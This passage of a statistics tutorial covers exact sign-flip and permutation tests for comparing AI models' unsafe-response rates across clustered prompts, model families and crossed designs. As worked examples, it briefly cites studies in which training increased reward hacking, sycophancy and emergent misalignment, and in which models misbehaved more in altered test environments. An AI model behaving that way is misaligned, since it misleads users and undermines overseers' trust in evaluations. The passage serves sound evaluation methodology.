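Leung worked out what this means for observations that form a network. A prompt set becomes a network if we link any two prompts that share a source or a topic. Leung proved that, under mild conditions, clusters become independent in large samples if and only if their conductance is low. A cluster's conductance is the number of links that leave it divided by the sum of its members' link counts. For example, a cluster with 40 internal links and 20 outward ones has a conductance of $20/(2 \times 40 + 20) = 0.2$. Some networks have no low-conductance clusters,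 but a clustering algorithm will still divide them into as many groups as the user requests. In Leung's simulations on such networks, the sign-flip test could reject far too often even in large samples.

Evaluators often classify prompts in two ways at once, for example by filling each of eight templates with the same five topics. Suppose the gap between the models varies by template and by topic, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average difference for a template then contains the average of the five topic effects, and all eight templates share that average. Ignoring sampling noise, the correlation between two templates is

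$$\frac{10^2/5}{10^2 + 10^2/5} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The topic effects that the templates share are part of the effect of interest if the claim concerns only these five topics. If the claim extends to new topics, these shared effects make a t-test on the eight template averages give false alarms 19% of the time. Flipping signs by topic instead of by template leaves only five signs, too few for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the clusters would then share template effects. A better design gives each template its own topics. Topic effects are then independent across templates, and flipping the signs of whole templates accounts for both topic and template variation.

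### Merging clusters

When two clusters share a source, the analyst can restore independence by merging them, which halves the number of sign patterns. Four originals with one paraphrase each become four clusters, for which the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125. No result can then be significant at the 5% level, but this accurately reflects the evidence available from four independent sources.

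Merging clusters requires a reason based on the prompts. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* deals with economic studies in which some clusters have to be combined before the effect can be estimated. Many combinations give a valid test in those studies, but the choice among them is arbitrary and affects power. The template differences in the invented data (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, -1 and -2) show how much the choice can matter.

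| Merged templates | Clusters left | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.086 |
| 1 with 2 | 7 | 0.17 |
| 7 with 8 | 7 | 0.094 |
| 1 with 8 | 7 | 0.047 |
| 1 with 8, and 2 with 7 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, 7 with 8 | 4 | 0.38 |

Merging template 8 with template 1 combines a negative difference with a large positive one. The combined difference is positive, and the gap between the models becomes significant. Three of the 28 ways to merge one pair of templates have this effect. A team that looked at the differences first could find one of them, and probably also a plausible reason to group the two templates. The guarantee holds only if the team would have chosen the same grouping whatever the results. Cai and colleagues also warn about such data snooping, and suggest combining the tests from several groupings when no single one is natural.

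An algorithm can group the prompts if it doesn't use the results under test. *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) proposes estimating the clusters from the data and then applying the sign-change test as if they were the true ones. The justification is asymptotic, so it provides little support for using the method with only a handful of templates. Grouping prompts by similar wording is safer because it doesn't use the models' responses, but similar wording is only a rough guide to whether two prompts expose the same weakness.

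### Checks with eight clusters

An analyst who doubts the symmetry assumption can list the differences and look for a long tail. With only eight differences, the sample skewness has a standard error of about 0.75 even if the data are normal. The invented data have a skewness of -0.29, so the underlying distribution could still be substantially skewed in either direction.

In the rare-failure example, this check reveals the skew only when the test doesn't reject. If the sample contains one bad template, the differences are seven values of -10 and one of 90. The skew is obvious, but the p-value is 1, so the test wouldn't have misled anyone. If the sample contains no bad templates, the differences show no skew and the test wrongly rejects.

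Calculating how common an unseen failure could be is more informative. If a share $\pi$ of templates would produce a severe failure, eight random templates miss all of them with probability $(1-\pi)^8$, which is 5% when $\pi = 0.31$. Observing no severe failure on eight templates is therefore consistent, at the usual 95% level, with up to 31% of templates producing one. If A is 10 points safer on the other 69%, a disadvantage of 22 points on the unseen 31% would cancel its lead.

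Cai (2021), in *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering*, proposes a test for dependence between clusters that works when there are few of them. Earlier tests need many units at one level of clustering or the other. The analyst has to specify larger groups known to be independent, such as the original requests behind the templates. The test counts how often the clusters within a group fall on the same side of the estimated effect. Because the true effect is unknown, the test computes a p-value for every possible value of the effect and uses the largest. By design, it cannot detect negative correlation, but such correlation is less of a worry because it tends to make tests conservative.

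With eight templates in four pairs, the test can't reject independence at the 5% level, even if the analyst knows the true effect and every paraphrase behaves exactly like its original. Two independent signs agree half the time, so all four pairs agree by chance with probability $1/16 = 0.0625$.

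## Shuffling model labels

Flipping signs by cluster compares two particular models. A team that has developed a safety method usually wants to know more broadly whether models trained with the method respond unsafely less often than models trained without it. The models are then the units, and the analyst shuffles the labels "trained" and "untrained" among them. Models that share a source undermine this test, but clusters that share one do not.

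### Moving whole rows

The analyst puts the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per prompt cluster. To compare the two groups of models, the analyst averages each row and runs a label permutation test on the averages, so each model's scores stay together.

If the models are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, the general proof for permutation tests applies and the p-value is exact. The cluster effect $\beta_k$ adds the same amount to every row, so it cancels from the difference between groups under every relabelling. Each relabelling moves whole rows, so the interaction $\gamma_{ik}$ and any dependence between clusters move with them. The proof assumes nothing about how the scores within a row are related, so the p-value is still exact if two templates paraphrase the same request.

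Shuffling the labels separately within each cluster gives far more arrangements, but it destroys the dependence within a row. Suppose six models respond unsafely at rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on each of eight templates, apart from template effects that all six share. A team trained three of them with a method that has no effect, and each of the 20 possible trios is equally likely to be the trained one. Moving whole rows gives a p-value of at least 0.10, so the test can't reject at the 5% level with six models. Shuffling within templates gives $20^8$ arrangements, about 26 billion, and falsely rejects at the 5% level for 8 of the 20 trios. If the trained trio is the three safest models, the p-value is below one in ten billion.

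The error arises because a real model keeps its level on all eight templates, while the shuffled groups mix high and low levels until their averages hardly differ. Let $\sigma_\alpha^2$ be the variance between models and $\sigma_\gamma^2$ the remaining variance of a single cell. Shuffling within clusters understates the variance of the group difference by a factor of

$$1 + (K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2}.$$

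This is the same variance ratio as for flipping single prompts, with models in place of templates. With eight clusters and $r = 0.5$, the ratio is 4.5, and a nominal 5% test gives false alarms about 36% of the time when the groups are large.

### Models that share a source

Rows are exchangeable only if every pair is equally related. If models A and B descend from the same base model and C does not, the scores of A and B are more alike than those of A and C, so swapping B with C changes the joint distribution. Models of different sizes from one family have this problem, and so do fine-tuned versions of one base model. Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training, are likely to be even more alike.

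Recent measurements of shared errors show that some models are much more closely related than others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered incorrectly would have chosen the same option a third of the time by chance. Two Llama models built on the same text model, one of them a vision version, did so 97% of the time. Agreement was also higher between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, which is a problem for comparisons of the latest systems.

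Agreement among models breaks exchangeability only when related models agree more with each other than with the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If a misleading option attracts every model equally, it is a question effect shared by all rows, and it cancels. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. The same study used the extra agreement between related models to sort all 37 into a family tree by their errors.

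Those studies measured wrong answers. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) covers unsafe ones. It reports average scores for 20 commercial models from ten providers on prompts from ten domains, such as self-harm and misinformation. The averages range from 86.2% safe responses for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R. A standard analysis of variance of these averages gives a correlation of about 0.9 between models from the same provider. For example, the three GPT-4.1 models scored 85.5%, 85.3% and 83.1%.

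A correlation like that makes a group comparison nearly worthless if each group is a single family. Suppose a team compares four versions of one trained model with four versions of one untrained model from another family, and the training has no effect. A t-test on the eight averages, which behaves much like the permutation test here, gives false alarms 13% of the time if scores within a family have a correlation of 0.2, 32% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.9. If scores within a family were identical, the true division would always be the most extreme of the 70 possible ones, and every evaluation would produce a p-value of 0.029.

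Contreras says that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google consistently ranked among the safest. Their ten models do fill the top ten places. Shuffling the labels among all 20 models gives that result a p-value of $2/184{,}756$, or about 0.00001. Averaging each provider's models and shuffling the ten providers gives $1/210$, or 0.005, so nearly all of the apparent strength came from counting each provider's models separately. Even 0.005 would be valid only if Contreras had named the four providers before seeing the scores, since some four providers always rank highest.

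Researchers can estimate these correlations for refusals from public data. AIMS's *HarmBench* page, from a group at Stanford, has the individual responses of 81 models to 400 harmful requests.

### Pairs and families

When all the models in a family received the safety method, or none did, the right fix is to average over the models in each family, as in the provider comparison. The labels are then shuffled across families, so the size of the reference set depends on the number of families.

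A better design is to train a version of each base model with the method and compare it with that base. The family effect then cancels within each pair, just as the cluster effect cancels when two models answer the same prompts. The analysis is a sign-flip test with base models in place of clusters, so a two-sided test at the 5% level again needs at least six base models.

Suppose unsafe-response rates vary between base models with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the method lowers them by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points from base to base. A test on six pairs, each with a trained and an untrained model from the same base, detects the effect 71% of the time. Comparing six trained models with six untrained ones from different bases detects it about 13% of the time, even though the smallest possible p-value is much lower, at 0.002 instead of 0.031.

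Fine-tuning a model on almost anything may change how often it refuses, so a difference between a model trained with the method and its untouched base could come from the extra training rather than the method. Comparing the model with a copy that had the same amount of neutral training removes that explanation. If the team tosses a coin to decide which of two copies gets the method, the test rests on actual random assignment.

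### What makes training runs independent

Studies of training methods often count runs instead of models. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar outputs to related inputs. They began with 108 "model organisms", open models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave, and recorded whether consistency training made the misbehaviour more or less common. Two of the seven methods reduced emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to give harmful answers after training on a narrow task, in 19 of 20 runs each. A binomial test treats the runs as 20 tosses of a fair coin and gives

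$$p = \frac{2(1 + 20)}{2^{20}} = 0.00004.$$

Rerunning a model with a new random seed doesn't create a new model. The study used five seeds for each of its smaller models, and its control runs consisted of four base models with five seeds each, so the 20 runs probably have the same layout. Suppose a method is neutral over the population of base models but shifts all runs of a given model in the same direction, up or down with equal probability. All four models then shift in the same direction 12.5% of the time, giving 20 runs out of 20 and a binomial p-value of 0.000002. They split three to one another 50% of the time, giving 15 out of 20 and a p-value of 0.041. The binomial test therefore rejects at the 5% level in 62.5% of studies of such a method.

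The base model seems to affect whether training increases or decreases a behavior. Consistency training raised sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes, by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking became more common in all ten runs, but those runs applied five methods to two closely related Llama models.

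With four base models, flipping the labels of whole models can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125. The four in the control runs include Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, so they cover only three families, which raises the limit to 0.25. Pooling methods doesn't lower this limit. Africa and Mani combined 174 sycophancy runs, of which only 43 showed a reduction, and got a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. Those runs start from at most 27 organisms, built on seven base models from four families. Several runs also share one organism's starting rate, so an error in measuring it shifts all their results the same way.

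A fair coin, with its 50% chance of a reduction, is also the wrong baseline for a claim about consistency itself. The control runs fine-tuned each organism on its own most likely answers, with no check for consistency, and emergent misalignment still fell in 80% of them. Africa and Mani also excluded runs in which the initial fine-tuning had failed to induce misbehaviour. If they judged this by the same measurement from which they calculated the change, organisms that scored too low by chance were dropped while those that scored too high stayed in, so even a method with no effect would show more reductions than increases.

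The effect sizes are better evidence than the p-values. The two methods cut emergent misalignment by about 17 percentage points on average, compared with 0.8 points in the control runs. The binomial test is also reasonable for the narrower claim that new seeds of the same base models would mostly show a reduction again. For base models outside the study, the evidence comes from three or four families.

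### One new model against many

When only one of $m$ models has had the new training, the p-value is the share of models that lie at least as far from the rest as that model does, so it can't be lower than $1/m$. In Contreras's data, Command R lies furthest from the others, which would give a p-value of exactly 0.05 if someone had singled it out in advance. Counting sibling models separately again inflates $m$.

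Standard methods that seem to avoid this limit produce too many false positives when few units are treated. Alvarez and colleagues simulated comparisons between a few treated units and 100 untreated ones, all drawn from the same normal distribution. A t-test with the usual robust standard errors, run at the 5% level, found a difference 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five. The test estimates the variance of the treated units from those units alone, and a single unit equals its own average, so its estimated variance is zero.

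A permutation test compares the new model's score with the spread of the untreated models' scores, which works only if the new model comes from an equally variable population. If its score has the same mean as the others but twice the standard deviation, it will be the most extreme of 20 about 30% of the time, rather than 5%. A new model can easily be less predictable than older ones, and its variability can't be estimated from a single score.

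### Groups with different spreads

The same problem affects larger groups. Let there be $a$ trained models whose average scores have variance $\sigma_1^2$, and $b$ untrained ones with variance $\sigma_0^2$. The difference between the group averages has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{a} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{b}.$$

Shuffling mixes the two kinds of model in proportion to their numbers. If the groups have equal means, the shuffled difference has a variance of approximately

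$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{b} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{a},$$

which is the same formula with the group sizes exchanged. When the groups are equal in size, the two variances agree. When they are unequal, the error depends on which group varies more. Suppose one group is a quarter the size of the other. If the small group has three times the standard deviation, a 5% test rejects a true hypothesis of equal means about 25% of the time in large samples. If the large group has three times the standard deviation, the rate is about 0.1%, and the test has very little power.

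Safety training is likely to change the spread as well as the mean, because models that refuse nearly everything all have rates close to zero. A test that compares a handful of trained models with many untrained ones will therefore often be conservative. A method that works on some models and backfires on others widens the spread among trained models, which has the opposite effect on the test.

With few models, equal group sizes don't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level. Suppose four trained models all have an unsafe-response rate of almost exactly 20%, and four untrained ones have rates spread symmetrically around 20%. All four untrained models fall on the same side of 20% with probability $2/16$. When they do, the groups separate completely and the p-value is $2/70 = 0.029$. The test therefore rejects 12.5% of the time at the 5% level, although the true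 means are equal.

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, proposed studentising the difference before shuffling:

$$T = \frac{\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/a + s_0^2/b}},$$

where $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the sample variances of the two groups, recalculated for every relabelling. As both groups grow, $T$ and its shuffled versions approach the same standard normal distribution whatever the two variances are, so the false-alarm rate approaches 5%. If the models are exchangeable, the test is also exact in samples of any size.

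The large-sample part of this result offers little protection when comparing four models with four. When the groups are equal in size, studentising doesn't change the p-value, because the total variation in the scores is fixed and so $T$ ranks the relabellings in the same order as the plain difference. The example with a false-alarm rate of 12.5% therefore still has that rate with $T$. When the groups are unequal, studentising does change the p-value, but a variance estimated from two or three models is very imprecise, and a sample variance can't be calculated from one model.

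### Several models within each cluster

Shuffling model labels within clusters is the correct way to test whether any of several particular models differ. Pitman's test for several treatments works this way. With three models and five clusters, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is $6/7{,}776$, or about 0.0008. But comparing only two of the three models on the same five clusters cannot give a p-value below 0.0625.

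The test's joint null hypothesis is that the three scores in each cluster are exchangeable. This holds under the sharp null when responses are sampled independently, even if two of the models are closely related.

Siblings do matter if the hypothesis is only that the models are equally safe on average. Suppose A and B are siblings that always have the same score, while C is unrelated and scores one point higher or lower in each cluster, with equal probability. C scores higher in all five clusters, or lower in all five, with probability $2/32$, or 6.25%. Only 3 in every 243 arrangements are then as extreme as the data, so the test gives a p-value of 0.012 about five times as often as it should.

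The error grows with the number of models. If the models form two families of identical models and there are many clusters, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 8% of the time with three models, 14% with six and 19% with 13. Two families provide only one independent contrast per cluster, but shuffling treats every model as a separate source of variation, so the shuffled scores rarely divide the models into two consistent groups as the real scores do.

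After a test of all three models rejects, an analyst who wants to know whether A differs from B has to run a new test that shuffles only A and B. C may be the model that differs, in which case its scores are not exchangeable with the others. Suppose A's unsafe-response rate is 4 points above B's on each of six clusters, while C's is 40 points above B's. Shuffling only A and B gives a p-value of $2/64 = 0.031$. Shuffling all three models gives a p-value of about 0.80 for the same gap between A and B, because most of those shuffles assign some of C's high scores to A or B.

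Including C in the shuffle can also produce false alarms. If A and B are equally safe on average but C's score always lies halfway between theirs, the shuffled gaps have half the variance of the real gap. With many clusters, a 5% test then rejects about 17% of the time.

With exactly three models, if a valid joint test rejects at the 5% level, each pair can have its own test at 5% with no further correction. Any two of the pairwise sharp nulls imply the third, so whenever more than one is true, the joint null is true and the joint test limits the risk of a false rejection. This argument doesn't extend to four models, where A may match B and C may match D while the two pairs differ.

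### Cells that belong together

The overall test in *PerfArena*, the code-speed benchmark, shuffles the labels of 13 models in this way. Each cell is one problem in one programming language. After each shuffle, the test refits the models' ratings, which are based on head-to-head wins, and compares their spread with the spread under the real labels. With 1,000 shuffles, it found differences in latency and energy use with p-values below 0.001 in both of the benchmark's competitions.

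The seven language versions of a problem are not independent. A model that picks a slow algorithm in Java is likely to pick it in C# as well, and shuffling labels separately in each language breaks that link. The paper's pairwise tests account for this by resampling whole problems. Resampling cells instead raised the number of significant latency differences from 42 to 53 among 78 pairs in the larger competition and from 21 to 33 in the smaller one.

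The latency results would probably remain significant under a stricter test, since the fastest model ranked between first and fifth in every language. The peak memory result in the smaller competition (10 problems, p = 0.019) is more fragile. A correlation of 0.05 between a model's advantage in one language and in another would multiply the variance by $1 + 6 \times 0.05 = 1.3$ and raise the p-value to about 0.10. The languages may be less closely linked for memory than for latency, because resampling whole problems reduced the number of significant pairs for memory only from six to five.

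The remedy is to apply the same reassignment of models to all seven languages of a problem. With 13 models, even two problems allow far more arrangements than the test needs. Failed solutions would have to move with the successful ones, so the null hypothesis would cover which programs work as well as how fast they run. This would change the hypothesis substantially in the smaller competition, where two of the models solved only about a third of the cells.

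### Twenty models in ten domains

Contreras made the opposite error and ignored the columns of the table. To test whether the 20 models differ, he ran a one-way analysis of variance, which treats each model's ten domain scores as ten independent measurements of the same quantity. He found $F(19, 180) = 1.68$ ($p = 0.04$). No pair of models differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons, although the highest and lowest averages were 34 points apart. Contreras attributed the lack of significant pairs to the small number of domains.

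The published averages suggest another cause. Domain averages ranged from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation, and every model was tested on the same ten domains. Differences between domains account for about 75% of what the analysis counted as error. Removing them gives $F(19, 171) = 6.4$, with a p-value far below 0.001. The smallest significant difference between two models falls from about 41 points to about 21, so the best and worst models differ clearly in the data Contreras already had.

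The corrected analysis still assumes that scores vary equally in every domain, but the standard deviation between models was 6.7 points for misinformation and 24.9 for sexually explicit content. Shuffling the 20 scores within each domain would avoid that assumption, because it compares each domain's scores only with each other. This would test the sharp null, which differences this large would almost certainly refute. Using the shuffle to test whether the models are equally safe on average over a wider range of domains would also require the models to be equally related, which the correlation of about 0.9 within providers rules out.

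## Crossed model and prompt effects

A safety team may want to claim that its new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) makes language models in general safer on harmful requests in general, but its evidence will come from only a few models and a few prompt clusters. Each sign-flip test described so far treats either the tested models or the tested clusters as fixed, so its result can generalise to other clusters or to other models, but not to both.

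### One change tested on every model and cluster

Suppose the team runs $M$ models on $K$ clusters twice, once with the old system prompt and once with the new one. Let $D_{ic}$ be the change in model $i$'s unsafe-response rate on cluster $c$. Subtraction removes the model's usual level and the cluster's usual difficulty, just as the shared cluster effect cancels when two named models answer the same prompts. What remains is

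$$D_{ic} = \theta + u_i + v_c + w_{ic}.$$

The overall effect $\theta$ is the average change over the populations of models and clusters. Some models respond more strongly to the new system prompt than others, and $u_i$ is model $i$'s departure from the average. Likewise, $v_c$ is the departure for cluster $c$. The last term, $w_{ic}$, contains whatever is particular to one model on one cluster, including sampling noise. We assume that the $u_i$, $v_c$ and $w_{ic}$ are all independent and symmetric around zero, with variances $\sigma_u^2$, $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$.

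In an invented example with four models and ten clusters, the models' average changes are -12, -6, -4 and 2 percentage points. The clusters' average changes are -8, -7, -7, -6, -5, -5, -4, -3, -3 and -2. Both lists average -5 points because they summarise the same 40 differences. All ten clusters improved, so flipping the signs of the cluster averages gives a p-value of $2/1{,}024 = 0.002$. Flipping the signs of the model averages gives $4/16 = 0.25$.

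Both p-values are exact, but for different hypotheses. The average over models on cluster $c$ is

$$\bar D_c = (\theta + \bar u) + v_c + \bar w_c.$$

For a claim about these four models, $\bar u$ is a fixed number, and the null hypothesis is that $\theta + \bar u = 0$. Under this hypothesis, the ten cluster averages are independent and symmetric around zero, as the sign-flip test requires. Flipping the signs of the model averages is likewise exact for the hypothesis that $\theta + \bar v = 0$, which concerns these ten clusters and a population of models. Neither test is exact for the hypothesis that $\theta = 0$, which concerns both populations.

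The size of the error follows from the variance of the overall average, which is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{MK}.$$

Flipping clusters estimates the variance from the spread among the cluster averages. All of them contain the same $\bar u$, so that spread reveals nothing about $\sigma_u^2/M$. The true variance is larger than the spread implies by a factor of

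$$1 + \frac{K\sigma_u^2}{M\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

With four models, ten clusters and equal variances, the factor is 3. A test at the 5% level rejects beyond 1.96 implied standard deviations, which is $1.96/\sqrt{3} = 1.13$ true ones. By the normal approximation, it rejects 26% of the time when the system prompt has no average effect. (A t-test on the ten averages allows for their small number and rejects 22% of the time.) The same approximation gives these false-alarm rates for other designs:

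| Models | 10 clusters | 30 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 46% | 67% |
| 10 | 16% | 31% | 54% |
| 20 | 11% | 21% | 41% |

Adding clusters makes the error worse, because the test's estimate of uncertainty shrinks while the average still covers the same few models. The error rates are lower when models respond alike. If the standard deviation of $u_i$ is a third of the other two, the 26% rate falls to 8%.

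Some evidence suggests that models respond differently to the same change. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of 23 models, adding irrelevant material to the environments made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less. Helm and Priebe found a similar split in a harmless setting, a simulated survey in which language models played shoppers. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model preferred sneakers to boots, while Qwen's model of the same size preferred boots.

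### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than half a century. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised researchers for testing many people on a short list of words and then drawing conclusions about language. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treats the chosen words as the only ones of interest. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on the debate, credits Coleman with raising the issue first, in 1964.

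A common response was to run one analysis over participants ($F_1$) and another over words ($F_2$), and to claim generality if both were significant. For a safety evaluation, that would mean flipping models in one test and clusters in another, and requiring both to reject. This rule is better than either test alone, but its false-alarm rate can still exceed 5%. The true variance of the overall average is at most twice the larger of the two implied variances. In a large table, both tests therefore reject a true hypothesis at most 17% of the time, and the rate approaches that limit when models and clusters contribute equally to the variance. With ten models, ten clusters, equal variances and normal effects, two t-tests both reject about 8.5% of the time.

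Clark's remedy was the statistic min $F' = F_1F_2/(F_1+F_2)$. In the paired comparison here, it divides the squared average by the sum of the variances implied by $F_1$ and $F_2$. That sum includes $\sigma_u^2/M$ and $\sigma_v^2/K$ once each, but $\sigma_w^2/(MK)$ twice. When neither models nor clusters vary, the test's false-alarm rate in large samples is about 0.6% instead of 5%.

Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that the false-alarm rate of $F_1$ or $F_2$ was at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases, while min $F'$ was very conservative when words varied little or participants responded alike. Brain imaging researchers later repeated the mistake of treating stimuli as fixed, this time with pictures and sounds. When *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* treated the stimuli as a sample, standardised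 effects often fell by half or more. The paper also surveyed 100 articles and found that over 60% should have used such an analysis.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) applied Clark's argument to language models by re-examining GSM-Symbolic. GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on 100 school mathematics problems and 50 variants of each. Accuracy was consistently lower on the variants, and GSM-Symbolic concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and compared originals with variants for each model separately, resampling whole templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, even before correction for multiple tests. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this removed significance in half of the remaining cases.

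Agreement among models does not necessarily make up for weak results on individual models, because every model answered variants of the same 100 problems and so all the models share the average of the same $v_c$. If the original versions of these problems happened to be a little easier than their variants, most models would decline together. A test that counts how many models declined flips models, and it supports a claim only about these 100 templates.

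### Why sign flips can't preserve both effects

A better choice of sign patterns can't repair the test. Suppose $\theta = 0$ and both $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are positive. Two differences for the same model on different clusters share $u_i$, so

$$\text{Cov}(D_{ic}, D_{ic'}) = \sigma_u^2.$$

Two differences on the same cluster for different models share $v_c$, so

$$\text{Cov}(D_{ic}, D_{i'c}) = \sigma_v^2.$$

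Suppose we multiply each cell by a sign $s_{ic}$, which is 1 or -1. The covariance between two cells in the same row becomes $s_{ic}s_{ic'}\sigma_u^2$, which is unchanged only if they have the same sign. Likewise, the covariance between two cells in the same column becomes $s_{ic}s_{i'c}\sigma_v^2$, so they must have the same sign too. Since we can get from any cell to any other by moving along a row and then a column, all cells must have the same sign. So the only ways to preserve the covariances are to leave the table unchanged or flip the sign of every cell.

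With only those two patterns, the reference set contains two totals of equal magnitude, so the two-sided p-value is always 1. If $\sigma_u^2$ were zero, the constraint on rows would disappear and flipping clusters would be exact for $\theta = 0$. That would require every model to respond to the new system prompt in the same way, apart from the interaction.

*Sign-Flipping Score Tests for Fixed Effects in Multivariate Clustered Data* (2026) has the same problem in experiments where each participant responds to every item. Its method flips signs by participant and can handle items that differ in difficulty, but it is limited when the effect being tested varies from item to item, as it does here through $v_c$.

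The proof applies to the whole table, but an analyst can still get independent units by discarding most of the cells. With six models and twelve clusters, the analyst divides the clusters at random among the models, two to each, and keeps only those 12 of the 72 cells. No two of the six model averages share a model or a cluster, so the averages are independent. If the effects are symmetric, flipping the signs of these averages gives an exact test of $\theta = 0$.

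The test loses less information than the number of discarded cells suggests. With equal variances $\sigma^2$, the overall average has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12}\right) = 0.33\,\sigma^2,$$

compared with $0.26\,\sigma^2$ for the full table. If the system prompt lowers unsafe-response rates by 10 points on average and each of the three standard deviations is 5 points, the test has 61% power. A team that plans for this test doesn't need to run the other 60 cells at all. If it runs them anyway, it has to fix the assignment before seeing the results, because different assignments give different p-values.

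The number of independent units can't exceed the number of models or the number of clusters, whichever is smaller. With four models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, even with a thousand clusters.

### Permuting rows and columns separately

Permutations can preserve the additive structure that sign flips destroy. If the $u_i$ are independent draws from one distribution, swapping two models leaves the joint distribution of the table unchanged, and so does swapping two clusters. A table is separately exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under any reordering of whole rows combined with any reordering of whole columns.

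Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026), in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*, built an exact test on this symmetry. Their main example is trade, where the rows are exporting countries, the columns are importing countries and each cell holds the trade from one to the other. The model for cell $(i,j)$ is

$$y_{ij} = x_{ij}^\top\gamma + d_{ij}\beta + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The null hypothesis is that $\beta$, the effect of the feature $d_{ij}$, is zero. The other covariates $x_{ij}$ are nuisance covariates, and the errors $\varepsilon_{ij}$ must be separately exchangeable given $x$ and $d$.

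This test can't show whether a new system prompt works on average. The effect $\theta$ is the same in every cell, so $d_{ij} = 1$ throughout. Reordering the rows and columns then leaves the total unchanged, so the p-value is always 1. Adding the same constant to every cell also keeps an array of errors separately exchangeable, so this symmetry can't distinguish an array with such an effect from one without.

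The test can detect the effect of a feature that varies from cell to cell. Evaluators often use language models to write prompts, and might suspect that a model is safer on prompts written by its own family. Suppose two models belong to family A and two to family B, and each family wrote five of the ten clusters. Now $y_{ic}$ is an unsafe-response rate under a single system prompt, and $d_{ic}$ is 1 if model $i$'s family wrote cluster $c$ and 0 otherwise. The statistic is the average rate in the 20 own-family cells minus the average in the other 20. Each model has five cells of each kind and each cluster has two of each kind, so differences in overall rate between models and between clusters cancel.

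There are $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ ways to assign the family labels to the models and $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways to assign the writers to the clusters. Swapping A and B in both assignments gives the same pattern, so the 1,512 combinations contain only 756 distinct patterns. Swapping them in only one assignment reverses the sign of the statistic, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/756 = 0.0026$.

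But models from the same family may break the symmetry. If both A models are weak on the same topics, swapping one of them with a B model changes the joint distribution. The analyst can then permute only the clusters, which keeps any relationship between the models intact. That test has 252 arrangements and a smallest p-value of 0.0079, but its conclusion applies only to the four tested models.

### Partialling out and the minimum statistic

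The example above has no other covariates, but an evaluator might also need to allow for model size and prompt length. These aren't exchangeable because each model has its own known size. Guo and colleagues handle such covariates in four steps.

1. Choose $L$ rearrangements of the rows and columns that form a group together with the original order.
2. For each rearrangement $k$, remove from the data everything that the nuisance covariates could explain in either the original order or order $k$. Economists call this partialling out.
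3. In what remains, compute $a_k$, the strength of the association between $d$ and the original outcomes, and $b_k$, the same quantity for the rearranged outcomes.
4. Compare the smallest $a_j$ with every $b_k$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \min_j a_j \le b_k\}}{L+1}.$$

The test needs the minimum because step 2 removes something different for each rearrangement, so the observed data have $L$ statistics instead of one. An ideal test would compare the minimum for the actual errors with the minimum for each rearranged set of errors. The general proof for permutation tests would make that test exact, but nobody can observe the rearranged errors. Each $b_k$ is one of the numbers included in the corresponding ideal minimum, so it is at least as large as that minimum. Using $b_k$ instead can only raise the p-value, so the guarantee still holds and the test is conservative.

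For the group in step 1, Guo and colleagues divide the rows into lists of $L+1$ and move every item in a list forward by $k$ places, with the last items wrapping around to the front. They do the same with the columns. These cyclic shifts form a group, and the smallest possible p-value is $1/(L+1)$, so reaching 0.05 requires lists of at least 20 items. Four models allow at most four shifts, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. If the lists must also divide ten clusters evenly, they can have at most two items, which raises the minimum to 0.5.

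The proof works for any group, so the analyst could lower the limit by using a larger one. But the minimum would then be taken over more versions of the data and would tend to be smaller, which would reduce power. The own-family example avoids this trade-off because its only nuisance term is a constant. Partialling out a constant gives the same result in every order, so all the $a_j$ are equal and the analyst can use all 756 patterns.

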